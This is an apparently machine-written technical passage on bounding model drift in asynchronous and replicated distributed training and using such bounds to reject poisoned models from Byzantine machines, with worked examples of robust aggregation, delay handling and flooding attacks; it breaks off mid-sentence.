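# Bounding model drift in asynchronous and replicated training, and using the bound to reject poisoned models

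## The problem: telling an honest model from a poisoned one

In distributed machine learning, many computers train one model together. Each machine keeps a copy of all or part of the model and exchanges copies and corrections with the others over a network. Honest machines, which follow the protocol, rarely hold identical copies, because messages arrive late and machines make some of their updates separately. A drift bound is a mathematical limit on how far apart honest copies should be. Some machines may be faulty or hostile, so a machine can use the bound to reject any copy beyond the limit, since an honest machine is unlikely to have sent it.

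Researchers first studied this problem in laboratory experiments, simulating the attacks themselves on image classifiers with at most tens of millions of parameters. Strangers now train much larger models together. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet by participants who could join and leave freely without approval. *Agora* (2026) describes another system open to anyone, built for scattered graphics processors of unequal capability.

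### How machines train a model together

A model, here, is the vector $\theta$ of all trainable parameters at one moment. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on the data, and the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An exact gradient would take a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate $g_t$ from a small random sample, the mini-batch, and steps the other way:

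$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step length and how quickly copies of the model can diverge, so it appears in every drift bound.

The classical way to distribute this work is to use a parameter server. Wan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training*, trace the design to DistBelief, an early large-scale system from 2012. The server stores the parameters. Workers fetch them, compute gradients on their own data and send the gradients back, and the server combines them to update the model. Clusters of identical, well-connected processors later made it standard for all machines to exchange data in lockstep instead. Lockstep is efficient only if every machine has the same amount of work. Wan and colleagues measured idle times of up to 50% when fine-tuning on texts of very uneven length. They increased speed by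 up to 36% by making every device a server for one slice of the model and a worker for the rest.

The word "synchronous" has two meanings in this literature. Training is synchronous when the update at step $t$ uses only gradients from step $t$. In asynchronous training a gradient may come from an older model, and its staleness $\tau$ is the number of updates applied between reading the model and applying the gradient. A network is synchronous when message delays have a known upper limit, so a machine that misses the deadline counts as crashed. Synchronous training can run over an asynchronous network, as it does in ByzSGD, the system that *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes. Much of the theory of drift between servers comes from work on ByzSGD and one other system.

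### Why honest copies differ

How far copies part depends on two properties of the problem besides the learning rate. One is the Lipschitz constant $l$ of the gradient, the largest ratio of change in the true gradient to change in the model:

$$\|\nabla L(x) - \nabla L(y)\| \le l\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

Take a model with a single parameter and the loss $L(\theta) = 2\theta^2$. The gradient is $4\theta$. Between $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 1.5$ it goes from 4 to 6, a change of 2 over a distance of 0.5. The ratio is 4, and it is 4 for any other pair, so $l = 4$. With many parameters, $l$ caps the curvature of the loss in every direction. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls the assumption essential to most analyses of gradient methods, because without it the gradient at a point would be a poor guide to how far to move. (Papers on hostile machines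 often write that "the loss" is Lipschitz continuous. The formula underneath is nearly always the one above, about the gradient.)

The other property is gradient noise. Suppose the data are numbers $x$ that average 0, and the loss on one of them is $2(\theta - x)^2$. Averaged over the data, this is the loss from before plus a constant. At $\theta = 1$ the true gradient is 4. A machine whose mini-batch averages $-0.5$ computes $4(1 + 0.5) = 6$, and one whose mini-batch averages $+0.5$ computes $4(1 - 0.5) = 2$. Both machines started from the same model and computed correctly, but one gradient is three times the other. Proofs usually assume a ceiling on the expected size of the deviation from the true gradient. This expected size shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the mini-batch size.

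If each of these machines updates its own copy with $\eta = 0.1$, one lands at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. This gap is the drift between replicas, and after one step it equals the learning rate times the difference between the gradients. From the second step on, the drift also depends on the Lipschitz constant, because the machines now compute gradients at different points. Even without noise, their gradients would differ by $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$. On this bowl-shaped loss, that difference pulls the copies back together. The loss of a neural network can also curve downwards, where the same difference pushes the copies apart, so a bound that uses only $l$ has to allow for this worse case.

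A model can drift over time even when there is only one copy. Without noise, a server starting at $\theta = 1$ moves to 0.6, 0.36, and then 0.216 in three steps. A slow worker read the model at 1 and computed a gradient of 4, which arrives after those three steps, with staleness $\tau = 3$. The model has moved by 0.784 since the worker read it. With a step size of 0.1, the server subtracts 0.4 and ends at $-0.184$, past the minimum, whereas a fresh gradient would have taken it to about 0.13. The standard remedy is a smaller step. According to the theory summarized in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), asynchronous SGD converges when the step size shrinks as the maximum delay grows.

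Such delays are now common. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) deals with language-model pretraining in which every gradient is one step old. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts at a task, but an older copy of the model may have produced them. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training as harder and less efficient as this delay grows. A machine that joins an open training run late also starts from stale parameters.

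### What a hostile machine can do

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) sorts the faults of distributed systems into four kinds. A machine can crash, fail to answer some messages, answer too early or too late, or behave arbitrarily. Arbitrary behaviour is called Byzantine, and it includes the other three.

The usual threat model has $n$ machines, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, and nobody knows which. One adversary controls all the Byzantine machines. It sees the training data and every message on the network, and its machines may send anything or stay silent. It cannot alter what honest machines send or forge identities. A poisoned model is a parameter vector that a Byzantine machine sends in place of the correct one. This threat is broader than data poisoning, which *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*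 (2025) defines as an attack in which Byzantine machines corrupt their training data beforehand and then follow the protocol.

Systems that separate workers from servers need a minimum number of each. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) presents LiuBei, which assumes a synchronous network. LiuBei needs at least $2f+1$ workers to withstand $f$ bad ones, so that most workers are honest, and at least $3f+1$ servers. ByzSGD, which runs over an asynchronous network, needs $3f+1$ workers and $3f+2$ servers. It needs the extra workers because a receiver can't tell a silent machine from a slow one, so it can safely wait for replies from only $n-f$ of the $n$ workers. Up to $f$ of those replies may still be Byzantine, so $n-f$ must be at least $2f+1$ for the honest replies to outnumber them.

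A single Byzantine machine can ruin an average. Suppose two honest workers send 1.0 and 1.2. An attacker who wants the average to be $-10$ sends $-32.2$, which makes the sum $-30$ and the average of the three values $-10$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if a server combines its inputs with any fixed non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result any vector.

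A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something that a minority cannot drag away. The median of the three numbers is 1.0, whatever size of lie the attacker tells. For vectors there are several such rules, among them the median taken coordinate by coordinate and minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the most tightly packed group of $n-f$ inputs. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, grade a rule $F$ by the smallest $\kappa$ for which

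$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

holds whatever the inputs, where $S$ is the set of $n-f$ honest machines and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest inputs. No rule gets $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, and no rule works at all unless $n > 2f$. In the example the honest average is 1.1 and the honest spread is 0.01. The median misses by 0.1, which squared is also 0.01, so the ratio is 1. That is exactly the floor for one attacker among three.

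So even the best rule's error depends on how much the honest machines disagree. Bareilles and colleagues set aside the case where all honest inputs are equal as uninteresting, because the correct value is then the one the majority sends. Drift makes the honest inputs differ, so that easy case no longer applies.

### Why the copies are not simply kept identical

Robust aggregation at the server does not help if the server itself is hostile, because a single server can write anything into the final model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a hospital or bank that trains a model across its branches and does not want to depend on one central computer. The natural solution is to replicate the server on several machines, and the classical way to keep the replicas identical is state machine replication. The replicas use a consensus protocol to agree on one order of updates, and all apply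 the updates in that order. A receiver could then ask several servers for the model and take the version that most of them send.

In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable server and noted in a footnote that state machine replication could provide one. They had already ruled out replication for the workers. If the workers agree on a sample of data, each must repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of sharing the work. If they agree on the update instead, they cannot check that anybody computed it from real data.

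Two years later, El-Mhamdi and colleagues extended the verdict to the servers. In the LiuBei paper, they object that agreement takes several rounds of communication per training step and needs duplicate workers running on the same batch, which is awkward when the data are private. In the ByzSGD paper, they object that replicas would have to exchange, and often resend, vectors of several hundred megabytes over a network that is already the bottleneck. They also argue that training doesn't need every replica to hold the same state, as consensus demands. It only has to end at a good model, so the replicas may differ mildly along the way.

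The largest network in those experiments took up 239 megabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, about six hundred times as much, so the objection to agreeing at every step is now stronger. Agreeing less often is more practical. In the Covenant run, each peer trained alone for 30 steps and then uploaded the change in its model, compressed more than 146-fold. A validator picked which uploads to use, and every peer applied the same ones, so they all began the next round from the same model. This works, but it relies heavily on the validator, and the copies still drift throughout each round's 30 steps. Each upload is the model at the start of the round minus the peer's model at the end, so it measures drift. Lidin and colleagues rescale uploads relative to their median length so that no abnormally large one can dominate, which amounts to a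 rough distance limit based on the other peers' uploads instead of a derivation.

### The task

A machine that receives a model has to decide whether to use it. It can measure the distance from that model to its own reference and compare this with how far apart honest copies could be at this point in training. Requiring an exact match wouldn't work, because honest models also differ from the reference.

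In LiuBei, each worker's reference is a guess at the next model, which it makes by applying its own gradient to its current model while the servers compute the next one. The worker then pulls a model from one server and compares it with the guess. If the pulled model looks suspicious, the worker discards it and tries the next server. With $f$ Byzantine servers, this usually takes one pull, and it takes at most $f+1$ if the test never rejects an honest model. A worker that aggregated models robustly would have to pull models from a majority of the servers at every step.

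A threshold can be too small or too large. In the earlier example, the receiver landed at 0.4 and its honest partner at 0.8, so a threshold of 0.3 wrongly rejects the partner. A threshold of 5 accepts a poisoned model at $\theta = 5$, where the loss is 50, compared with 0.32 at the receiver's own model. A threshold just above 0.4 is about right, but an attacker can still pass by sending any model within that distance. A distance filter therefore limits how much harm one message can do, but cannot certify that the sender is honest.

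Building such a filter, and finding out what it is worth, takes six steps:

1. Bound the drift. From the learning rate, the Lipschitz constant, the noise and the schedule of exchanges, derive how far a model moves while an update is in transit, and how far replicas part while they train separately.
2. Contract the replicas. Every $T$ steps they exchange models and combine them by a robust rule. Otherwise the gap, and any honest threshold with it, would keep growing.
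3. Turn the bound into a threshold that a receiver can compute from what it has.
4. Add a second test, of how fast the gradient changes relative to the model, because distance alone leaves an attacker free to choose any direction.
5. Calibrate. For a real network nobody hands over $l$ or the noise level, and a guess that is ten times too high gives a filter that stops very little.
6. Attack the result with models built to sit just inside the threshold.

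## Bounding how far a model moves while an update is in transit

The simplest drift bound compares a model when a worker reads it with the same model when the server applies that worker's gradient. How far the model moves in between depends on the number and size of the updates.

### From one step to many

An SGD update changes the model by exactly $-\eta_t g_t$, so the distance it covers is the learning rate times the length of the gradient:

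$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\| = \eta_t\,\|g_t\|$$

The same holds for any optimizer if $g_t$ stands for the vector that the optimizer actually applies, which under Adam is a rescaled gradient. Over $\tau$ updates the steps may point in different directions and partly undo each other. The straight line between the end points is never longer than the path, so adding up the step lengths gives an upper limit:

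$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-\tau}\| \;\le\; \sum_{s=t-\tau}^{t-1}\eta_s\|g_s\| \;\le\; \eta\,\tau\,G$$

The last form assumes that the learning rate is constant and that no gradient is longer than $G$. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\tau = 8$ and $G = 2$, the model has moved by at most 0.16.

The bound holds whether the eight gradients were fresh or stale, because $G$ limits the length of both. A neural network's loss does not guarantee such a limit, but a server can impose one by clipping, which means scaling any gradient longer than $G$ down to length $G$ before applying it. Clipping also limits gradients from Byzantine workers, which could otherwise move the model any distance in a single step.

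The limit is usually loose. In the earlier one-parameter example, with $\eta = 0.1$ and no gradient larger than 4 in magnitude, three steps can move the model by at most 1.2. The model moved only 0.784 because the gradients shrank as it approached the minimum.

Noise loosens it further, since random errors in successive gradients rarely all point the same way. Split each gradient into the true gradient at the worker's model, no longer than $\bar G$, and an error that averages zero and has an expected squared length of at most $\sigma^2$. The true gradients can line up, so the squared length of their sum can reach $\tau^2\bar G^2$. The errors come from independent mini-batches. Their cross terms average out, and the expected squared length of their sum is at most $\tau\sigma^2$. Because $\|a+b\|^2 \le 2\|a\|^2 + 2\|b\|^2$,

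$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-\tau}\|^2 \;\le\; 2\eta^2\left(\tau^2\bar G^2 + \tau\sigma^2\right)$$

With $\bar G = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.9$, which fit the ceiling of 2 on the whole gradient, the root of the right-hand side is 0.095 for eight steps, compared with 0.16 before. Noise makes up 64% of the squared figure. At $\tau = 800$ its share is below 2%, so over long delays the limit again grows in proportion to the delay. Because the new limit applies to an average, an honest model will sometimes lie farther away than 0.095, whereas with clipping none can lie farther away than 0.16.

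### The error of a stale gradient

The Lipschitz constant turns a distance between models into a difference between gradients:

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_t)-\nabla L(\theta_{t-\tau})\| \;\le\; l\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-\tau}\| \;\le\; l\,\eta\,\tau\,G$$

With $l = 4$, a drift of 0.16 means the stale gradient is wrong by at most 0.64, about a third of the length of the longest possible gradient. In general, this ratio is $l\eta\tau$. If it exceeds 1, the bound no longer guarantees that the stale gradient resembles the current one. Keeping $\eta$ below $1/(l\tau)$ avoids this. In *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD*, Dahan, Reshef and colleagues (2026) describe several methods that adjust the learning rate to each observed delay in this way, but they object that $l$ and the noise level are generally unknown and that the delay can vary a lot between updates.

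Shrinking the step is necessary. Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, prove this with the loss $\theta^2/2$, whose gradient is $\theta$, and two threads that share one model. Suppose both threads read the model at $\theta = 1$, and the learning rate is 0.1. One thread takes 60 steps alone, each of which multiplies the model by 0.9, and reaches 0.0018. The other then applies the gradient of 1 that it computed at the start, which moves the model to $-0.098$. Twenty-two undisturbed steps would have brought the model just as close to the minimum, so one late gradient, computed correctly, has undone 38 steps. Someone who controls only the timing of messages can therefore slow training by a factor proportional to $\tau$, unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate.

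### Learning-rate schedules and momentum

When the learning rate changes during the delay, the limit is $G$ times the sum of the rates in that window. If the rate drops from 0.01 to 0.005 halfway through the eight steps, the rates add up to 0.06 and the limit is 0.12. A receiver that used the current rate for all eight steps would get 0.08, and might reject an honestly trained model. During warm-up, when the rate climbs from near zero, the same shortcut makes the limit too loose. If the rate rises by 0.00001 per step, the first eight rates add up to 0.00036, while eight times the latest rate is 0.00064.

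Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running combination of past ones, and it comes in two common versions. Under $m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + g_t$ with $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient has weight 1 in its own step, 0.9 in the next, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. These weights add up to $1/(1-\mu) = 10$, so each step can be ten times as long, and the limit of 0.16 becomes 1.6. *Ordered Local Momentum for Asynchronous Distributed Learning under Arbitrary Delays* (2026) has a related penalty, a factor of $1/(1-\mu)^2$ on the noise terms in its convergence bound. Under $m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + (1-\mu) g_t$, the weights add up to at most 1, and the limit stays at 0.16. A copied drift formula is therefore valid only if it assumes the version the training code uses. Both versions also spread the noise of one mini-batch over many steps, so the errors of successive steps are no longer independent and the $\tau\sigma^2$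 term above no longer applies.

### Elastic consistency

Late updates are only one reason why a machine may compute its gradient from the wrong model. Nadiradze, Markov and colleagues (2020), in *Elastic Consistency*, give one condition that covers most of the others. Let $\theta_t$ be the model with every update so far applied, and let $v_t^i$ be the copy from which machine $i$ computes its gradient, which they call its view. A system is elastically consistent if there is a constant $B$ such that, for every machine and every step,

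$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_t - v_t^i\|^2 \;\le\; \eta^2 B^2$$

The constant $B$ may depend on the system but not on $t$, so the drift must not build up over the run. The drift must also shrink with the learning rate. For a single server with delays of at most $\tau$, the earlier argument gives $B = \tau M$, where $M^2$ is an upper bound on the expected squared length of a gradient.

Nadiradze and colleagues work out $B$ for several kinds of system. The last column of the table gives $\eta B$ for $\eta = 0.01$, $M = 2$, $\sigma = 1.9$, $\tau = 8$, $n = 10$ machines, $f = 2$ faults, $d = 10^6$ parameters and $\gamma = 0.9$. Here $\gamma$ is the largest share of a gradient's squared length that compression can lose.

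| System | Constant $B$ | Example $\eta B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threads sharing one memory, delay at most $\tau$ | $\sqrt{d}\,\tau M$ | 160 |
| Machines exchanging messages, delay at most $\tau$ | $(n-1)\tau M/n$ | 0.144 |
| Lockstep training with $f$ crashes or lost messages | $fM/n$ | 0.004 |
| Compressed gradients, with the lost part added to the next one | $M\sqrt{(2-\gamma)\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3}$ | 0.63 |
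| Machines that run up to one step ahead and fill gaps with their own gradient | $3\sigma$ | 0.057 |

A constant that is good enough for a convergence proof can be too large to use as a rejection threshold. In shared memory, threads read the model one parameter at a time while others are writing to it, so the bound includes a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. A filter set at 160 would let almost anything through. Heavy compression also makes the bound large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $B$ is about $1{,}000M$.

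The last row does not involve $M$. A machine that is missing another machine's gradient substitutes its own, then corrects the step when the missing gradient arrives. Two honest gradients from nearby models have nearly the same mean, so their difference is mostly noise. This helps early in training, when the true gradient is large and $M$ is much larger than $\sigma$.

Elastic consistency is enough for SGD to converge. For a smooth loss, convex or not, with one gradient per update, $N \ge 36\,l^2$ steps and $\eta = 1/\sqrt{N}$, Nadiradze and colleagues prove that

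$$\min_{t<N}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(L(\theta_0)-L^*)+6l\sigma^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{2l^2B^2}{N} + \frac{6l^3B^2}{N\sqrt{N}}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Drift enters only through terms that fall at least as fast as $1/N$, while the noise term falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $B = \tau M = 16$ and the other numbers as before, a run of 10,000 steps has the familiar learning rate of 0.01. The main drift term is then 0.82 and the noise term 0.87. After a million steps, at a rate of 0.001, they are 0.008 and 0.087, so a long run can absorb a good deal of drift.

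This matters for filtering because the condition allows a view to be wrong for any reason, and Nadiradze and colleagues include even adversarial noise. Suppose a worker accepts any model within $\eta B$ of the correct one, computes a gradient there and sends the gradient to an honest server. The convergence result covers that worker even if a Byzantine machine chose the model. It does not cover a machine that adopts the poisoned model as its own state and continues from it, since the errors could then add up from step to step and no fixed $B$ would hold. The worker can also measure only the model's distance from its own reference, which has itself drifted, so $B$ has to account for both that distance and the reference's distance from the correct model.

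A large threshold can also slow training. On a quadratic loss, an adversary that keeps every view as wrong as the condition allows can make the number of steps needed grow in proportion to $B^2$, so doubling the threshold could quadruple the training time in the worst case.

Nadiradze and colleagues also tested the idea with a scheduler that lets a machine start its next step before all the other gradients have arrived. They used two machines to train an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy correlated strongly with how tight they kept the bound. A version that waited for only 80% of the parameters ran about 20% faster than one that waited for all of them, with no loss of accuracy.

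### Delays without a ceiling

So far $\tau$ has been a known maximum delay. In practice the maximum can be enormous, because one laptop that goes to sleep may return its gradient thousands of updates later. *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (Attia, Gaash and Koren, 2024) gives a short proof that the average delay never exceeds $n-1$, however unequal the $n$ machines are. The stretches between one machine's successive updates don't overlap, so in a run of $N$ updates they add up to at most $N$, and across all $n$ machines to at most $nN$. Each stretch includes the machine's own update, which doesn't count as delay. Removing those $N$ updates leaves a total delay of at most $(n-1)N$, which averages to at most $n-1$ per update. At least half the delays are therefore shorter than $2n$, which *Ordered Local Momentum* uses in its proof.

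A convergence proof can exploit this because occasional very stale gradients do limited harm to a long run. Plain asynchronous SGD with a fixed learning rate cannot. Attia and colleagues construct delays whose average is small and whose maximum still governs the worst case. Something in the algorithm has to change, and researchers have tried several things:

- Picky SGD, from *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays* (2021), ignores a stale gradient if the model it came from is too far from the current one. This makes the convergence rate depend on the average delay. It is already a distance filter, though one meant for honest machines.
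- Attia and colleagues drop stale gradients and collect the rest into mini-batches. Their rate depends on whichever quantile of the delays gives the best result, for example the median, which is at most twice the average and can be zero when the average is huge. One version needs no advance knowledge of the delays.
- *Ringmaster ASGD* (2025) ignores every gradient with a delay above a chosen threshold $R$, which then takes the place of the maximum delay in the rate. With the right $R$, the method reaches the best possible training time when each machine computes at a fixed speed.
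- Ringleader ASGD, from *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026), makes exactly one update per worker in each round. No delay can then exceed $2n-2$. With ten workers that is 18, and the drift limit in the running example is 0.36.

Dahan and colleagues object to dropping late gradients because delays often depend on the data. A long text or video clip takes longer to process, so a server that discards or shrinks late gradients trains mostly on short examples. (The noise bound above has the same weakness, because it assumes that a gradient's delay is independent of its content.) Their alternative, ordered momentum, gives each late gradient exactly the weight it would have had if it had arrived on time, $(1-\mu)\mu^\tau$. At any moment, the result differs from momentum without delays only by the gradients still in progress, and there are at most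 $n-1$ of these, however long each takes. For smooth convex losses, a version with a second averaging step converges at the same rate with data-dependent delays as the best known method does without them.

Older proofs for plain asynchronous SGD use a similar count. As Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, these proofs compare the real model with an imaginary one that receives every gradient without delay. The two differ by at most $n-1$ gradients, so their distance is at most $\eta(n-1)G$, or 0.18 with ten machines in the running example. No machine holds the imaginary model, so a filter cannot measure a distance to it.

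These results therefore help a filter less than they help a convergence proof, because a filter has to judge each message separately and an average is a poor guide to any single message. If the server numbers its models, it can compute each gradient's actual delay $\tau$ and use the limit $\eta\tau G$. For a gradient that is 9,000 updates old, that limit is 180, which is too loose to be useful. A threshold based on the average delay would reject this gradient even if it came from an honest worker. The practical choice is to cap the delay, as Ringmaster does, and accept some of the bias that Dahan and colleagues describe.

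### Flooding

All of this assumes that machines send updates only as fast as they can compute them, but a Byzantine machine need not compute anything. Suppose nine honest workers each need a minute to compute a gradient, and one attacker sends 1,000 messages in that minute. Each honest gradient then arrives about 1,008 updates late, and its drift limit rises from 0.18 (for a delay of 9) to about 20. The average delay is still 9, because the attacker's updates have almost no delay. The proof of Attia and colleagues remains correct, but we can no longer use it to learn anything about the honest machines.

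Each gradient in the attacker's flood can move the model by up to $\eta G$, even after clipping. The flood also makes honest gradients look suspiciously late, so a server that drops late messages will drop mostly honest gradients.

Systems in which machines exchange whole models can also be flooded if any machine may send a model unasked. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) contrasts this "push" design with a "pull" design, in which each machine chooses whom to ask. Pulling makes flooding impossible, but a Byzantine machine can still slow the others down by holding back its answer. The deadlines of a synchronous network prevent this, but the paper leaves the asynchronous case open. LiuBei's workers pull models over a synchronous network, so they avoid both problems.

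### Limiting the share of hostile updates

*Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) replaces the usual limit on Byzantine workers with a limit on Byzantine updates. At every point in the run, fewer than half of the updates so far may come from Byzantine workers. The server keeps the latest vector from each worker and combines these vectors with a robust rule that weights each worker by the number of updates it has sent.

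Suppose one fast honest worker has sent 60 updates and its latest value is 1.0, while two slow attackers have sent 20 each and both report 9.0. The ordinary median is 9.0, but the weighted median is 1.0 because the honest worker holds 60% of the weight. The weighted rule can therefore tolerate a majority of hostile workers if they are slow enough to hold less than half the weight. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100, used 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, with the attackers sending 30% or 40% of the updates. The weighted rules consistently gave higher accuracy than the unweighted ones.

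The method also comes with an unusual drift bound. Workers compute their gradients at a running average of all past models, with more weight on recent ones, and such an average moves less and less as the run goes on. Between a worker's successive readings, when it has sent $s$ updates, the model moves by at most

$$\frac{4KD}{s-1}$$

$D$ is the diameter of the region to which the algorithm confines the model, and $K$ is the ratio between a worker's longest and shortest delay. With $D = 10$ and $K = 2$, the limit is 0.8 after 101 updates and 0.08 after 1,001. The limit does not include the learning rate, the gradient length or the absolute delay. A longer delay gives the model more time to move, but when a worker is always slow, the run also grows longer between its updates, and the two effects cancel.

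Dahan and Levy's main theorem applies to convex losses. Even with Byzantine workers present, the excess loss falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is the optimal rate. The longest current delay, averaged over the run, affects only a term that falls as $1/N$. But $K$ multiplies the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term, so the result still needs delays that don't vary too much. Flooding can break this assumption by abruptly lengthening honest delays. It can also break the assumption that the attacker sends no more than half of all updates, and the weighting then favours the attacker. Large models also need a lot of storage. At 144 gigabytes per vector, keeping the latest one from each of 20 workers takes almost three terabytes.

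### THROTTLE: making repeated updates count less

Otsuka and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their algorithm, THROTTLE, divides training into rounds. A client's first gradient in a round has weight $1/n$, its second $1/q$, its third $1/q^2$ and so on, for a chosen $q > 1$. However many messages a client sends, its weights in one round add up to less than

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}$$

With 20 clients and $q = 1.5$, the total is 2.05. A very large $q$ leaves only the first gradients, which makes training synchronous. As $q$ approaches 1, repeated gradients get almost full weight, as in ordinary asynchronous SGD.

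A round ends when every client has reported at least once. The server then sends the current model to everyone and discards all computations in progress. After this hard restart, the clients' first gradients all come from the same model, so a robust rule can compare them. The server applies each gradient as it arrives, so it uses a rule that can treat inputs one at a time. Centred clipping, for example, limits how far each gradient may lie from an anchor, here the average of the previous round's first gradients. Otsuka and colleagues prove that a rule that processes each input by itself cannot be robust without an anchor. For later gradients in the round, the server only clips the length.

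From these weights follows a drift bound that does not contain the delay at all. In the analysis, a processed first gradient is no longer than $3G$ and a repeated one no longer than $G$. Adding up the weights of all clients, the model can move within a round by at most

$$\eta G\left(3 + \frac{n}{q-1}\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $G = 2$, $n = 20$ and $q = 1.5$, the bound is 0.86, however many messages the attackers send. With $q = 1.1$, it is 4.06. A receiver that holds the model from the start of the round could use this bound as a threshold without any timing information.

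The convergence guarantee is weaker than it looks. Without attackers, and with $q$ near 1, the rate is close to the known one for asynchronous SGD. With $f$ Byzantine clients there remains an error that does not vanish with more training, of the order of

$$\left(c\,\delta\sigma^2 + \frac{G^2 f^2}{(q-1)^2}\right)\theta_N$$

where $\delta$ is the share of Byzantine clients, $c$ describes the quality of the robust rule, and $\theta_N$ is the number of rounds divided by the number of effective steps, which count each update by its weight. This ratio cannot fall below $1/(1+n/(q-1))$. In the experiments on hostile clients, $f$ was 5 and $q$ was 1.1 or 1.5. (The main text gives $n$ as 25 and the appendix as 20.) The remaining error is then at least about $2G^2$ for $q = 1.5$ and $10G^2$ for $q = 1.1$. But no squared gradient can exceed $G^2$ in the first place, so at these settings the theorem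 guarantees nothing, and the case for THROTTLE rests on the experiments.

THROTTLE's results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. Otsuka and colleagues trained a network with 66,230 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. In the heaviest floods, attackers sent 94% of all updates, and THROTTLE kept a high accuracy where several other methods failed. It did badly against the Empire attack, which involves no flooding. In this attack, Byzantine clients send the average honest gradient multiplied by $-6$. THROTTLE reached 59.6% and 61.5% accuracy with its two settings, compared with 94.0% for the method of Dahan and Levy and 96.0% for a buffered method with momentum. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum and tuning the clipping would narrow the gap.

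THROTTLE also helped without an attack. On a least-squares problem with 40 workers, its final error was 19 to 54 times smaller than asynchronous SGD's for the same number of computed gradients. Giving repeated updates less weight allowed a larger learning rate. One worker that slept for 100 times its computing time after every gradient made little difference, at least per gradient computed.

That comparison does not count the time spent waiting, which a Byzantine client can extend indefinitely. A THROTTLE round ends only when every client has reported, so if one client never reports, the weights never reset and honest clients' updates shrink with each repetition. At $q = 1.5$, the twentieth repeated gradient from an honest client has a weight of only 0.0003, and training stalls. ByzSGD avoids this problem by waiting for only $n-f$ replies. THROTTLE has no such rule, although it bounds the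 drift under any flood of updates.

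## Bounding how far honest replicas drift apart

When a single server holds the model, the bound only has to cover drift while an update is in transit. Replicated servers each update their own copy, so the gap between two copies can grow at every step.

In LiuBei and ByzSGD, every worker sends its gradient to every server. Each server uses minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) to combine the gradients it receives, then updates its own model. The servers work separately for $T$ steps and then exchange models.

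If all workers are honest and the network is synchronous, the servers' models stay identical without the servers exchanging anything, because they start from the same random seed, receive the same gradients and apply the same deterministic rule. A Byzantine worker can make the models diverge by sending each server a different gradient. The servers could detect this by comparing what they received, but that would take the extra communication that both systems are designed to avoid. In an asynchronous network, the models diverge even without an attacker, because each server uses the first gradients to arrive, which may come from different workers at each server.

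### Minimum-diameter averaging

The diameter of a group of gradients is the largest distance between any two of them. MDA looks at every possible group of $n-f$ gradients, picks the group $S$ with the smallest diameter and averages it:

$$\mathrm{MDA}(g_1,\dots,g_n)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}g_i, \qquad S=\arg\min_{|Q|=n-f}\;\max_{i,j\in Q}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

In the earlier example, two of the three workers are honest and send 1.0 and 1.2. With $n=3$ and $f=1$, MDA averages the two values closest to each other.

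| The attacker sends | Closest pair | MDA output |
|---|---|---|
| $-32.2$ | 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 and 1.0 | 0.905 |
| 1.39 | 1.2 and 1.39 | 1.295 |

The huge lie that ruined the average has no effect here. The attacker does better with a small lie, because a value gets into the chosen pair if it is slightly closer to one honest gradient than the two honest gradients are to each other. If the attacker sends 0.81 to one server and 1.39 to another, the servers' outputs differ by 0.39, almost twice the honest gap of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two models are 0.039 apart after one step.

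Checking every group takes a lot of computation. With 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, there are 125,970 groups of 12. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept the computation because the network, not the processor, limits the speed of their system.

### Two servers' outputs differ by at most three times the honest gap

Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two honest gradients in the current step. Both papers prove that the MDA outputs of two honest servers, $x$ and $z$, satisfy

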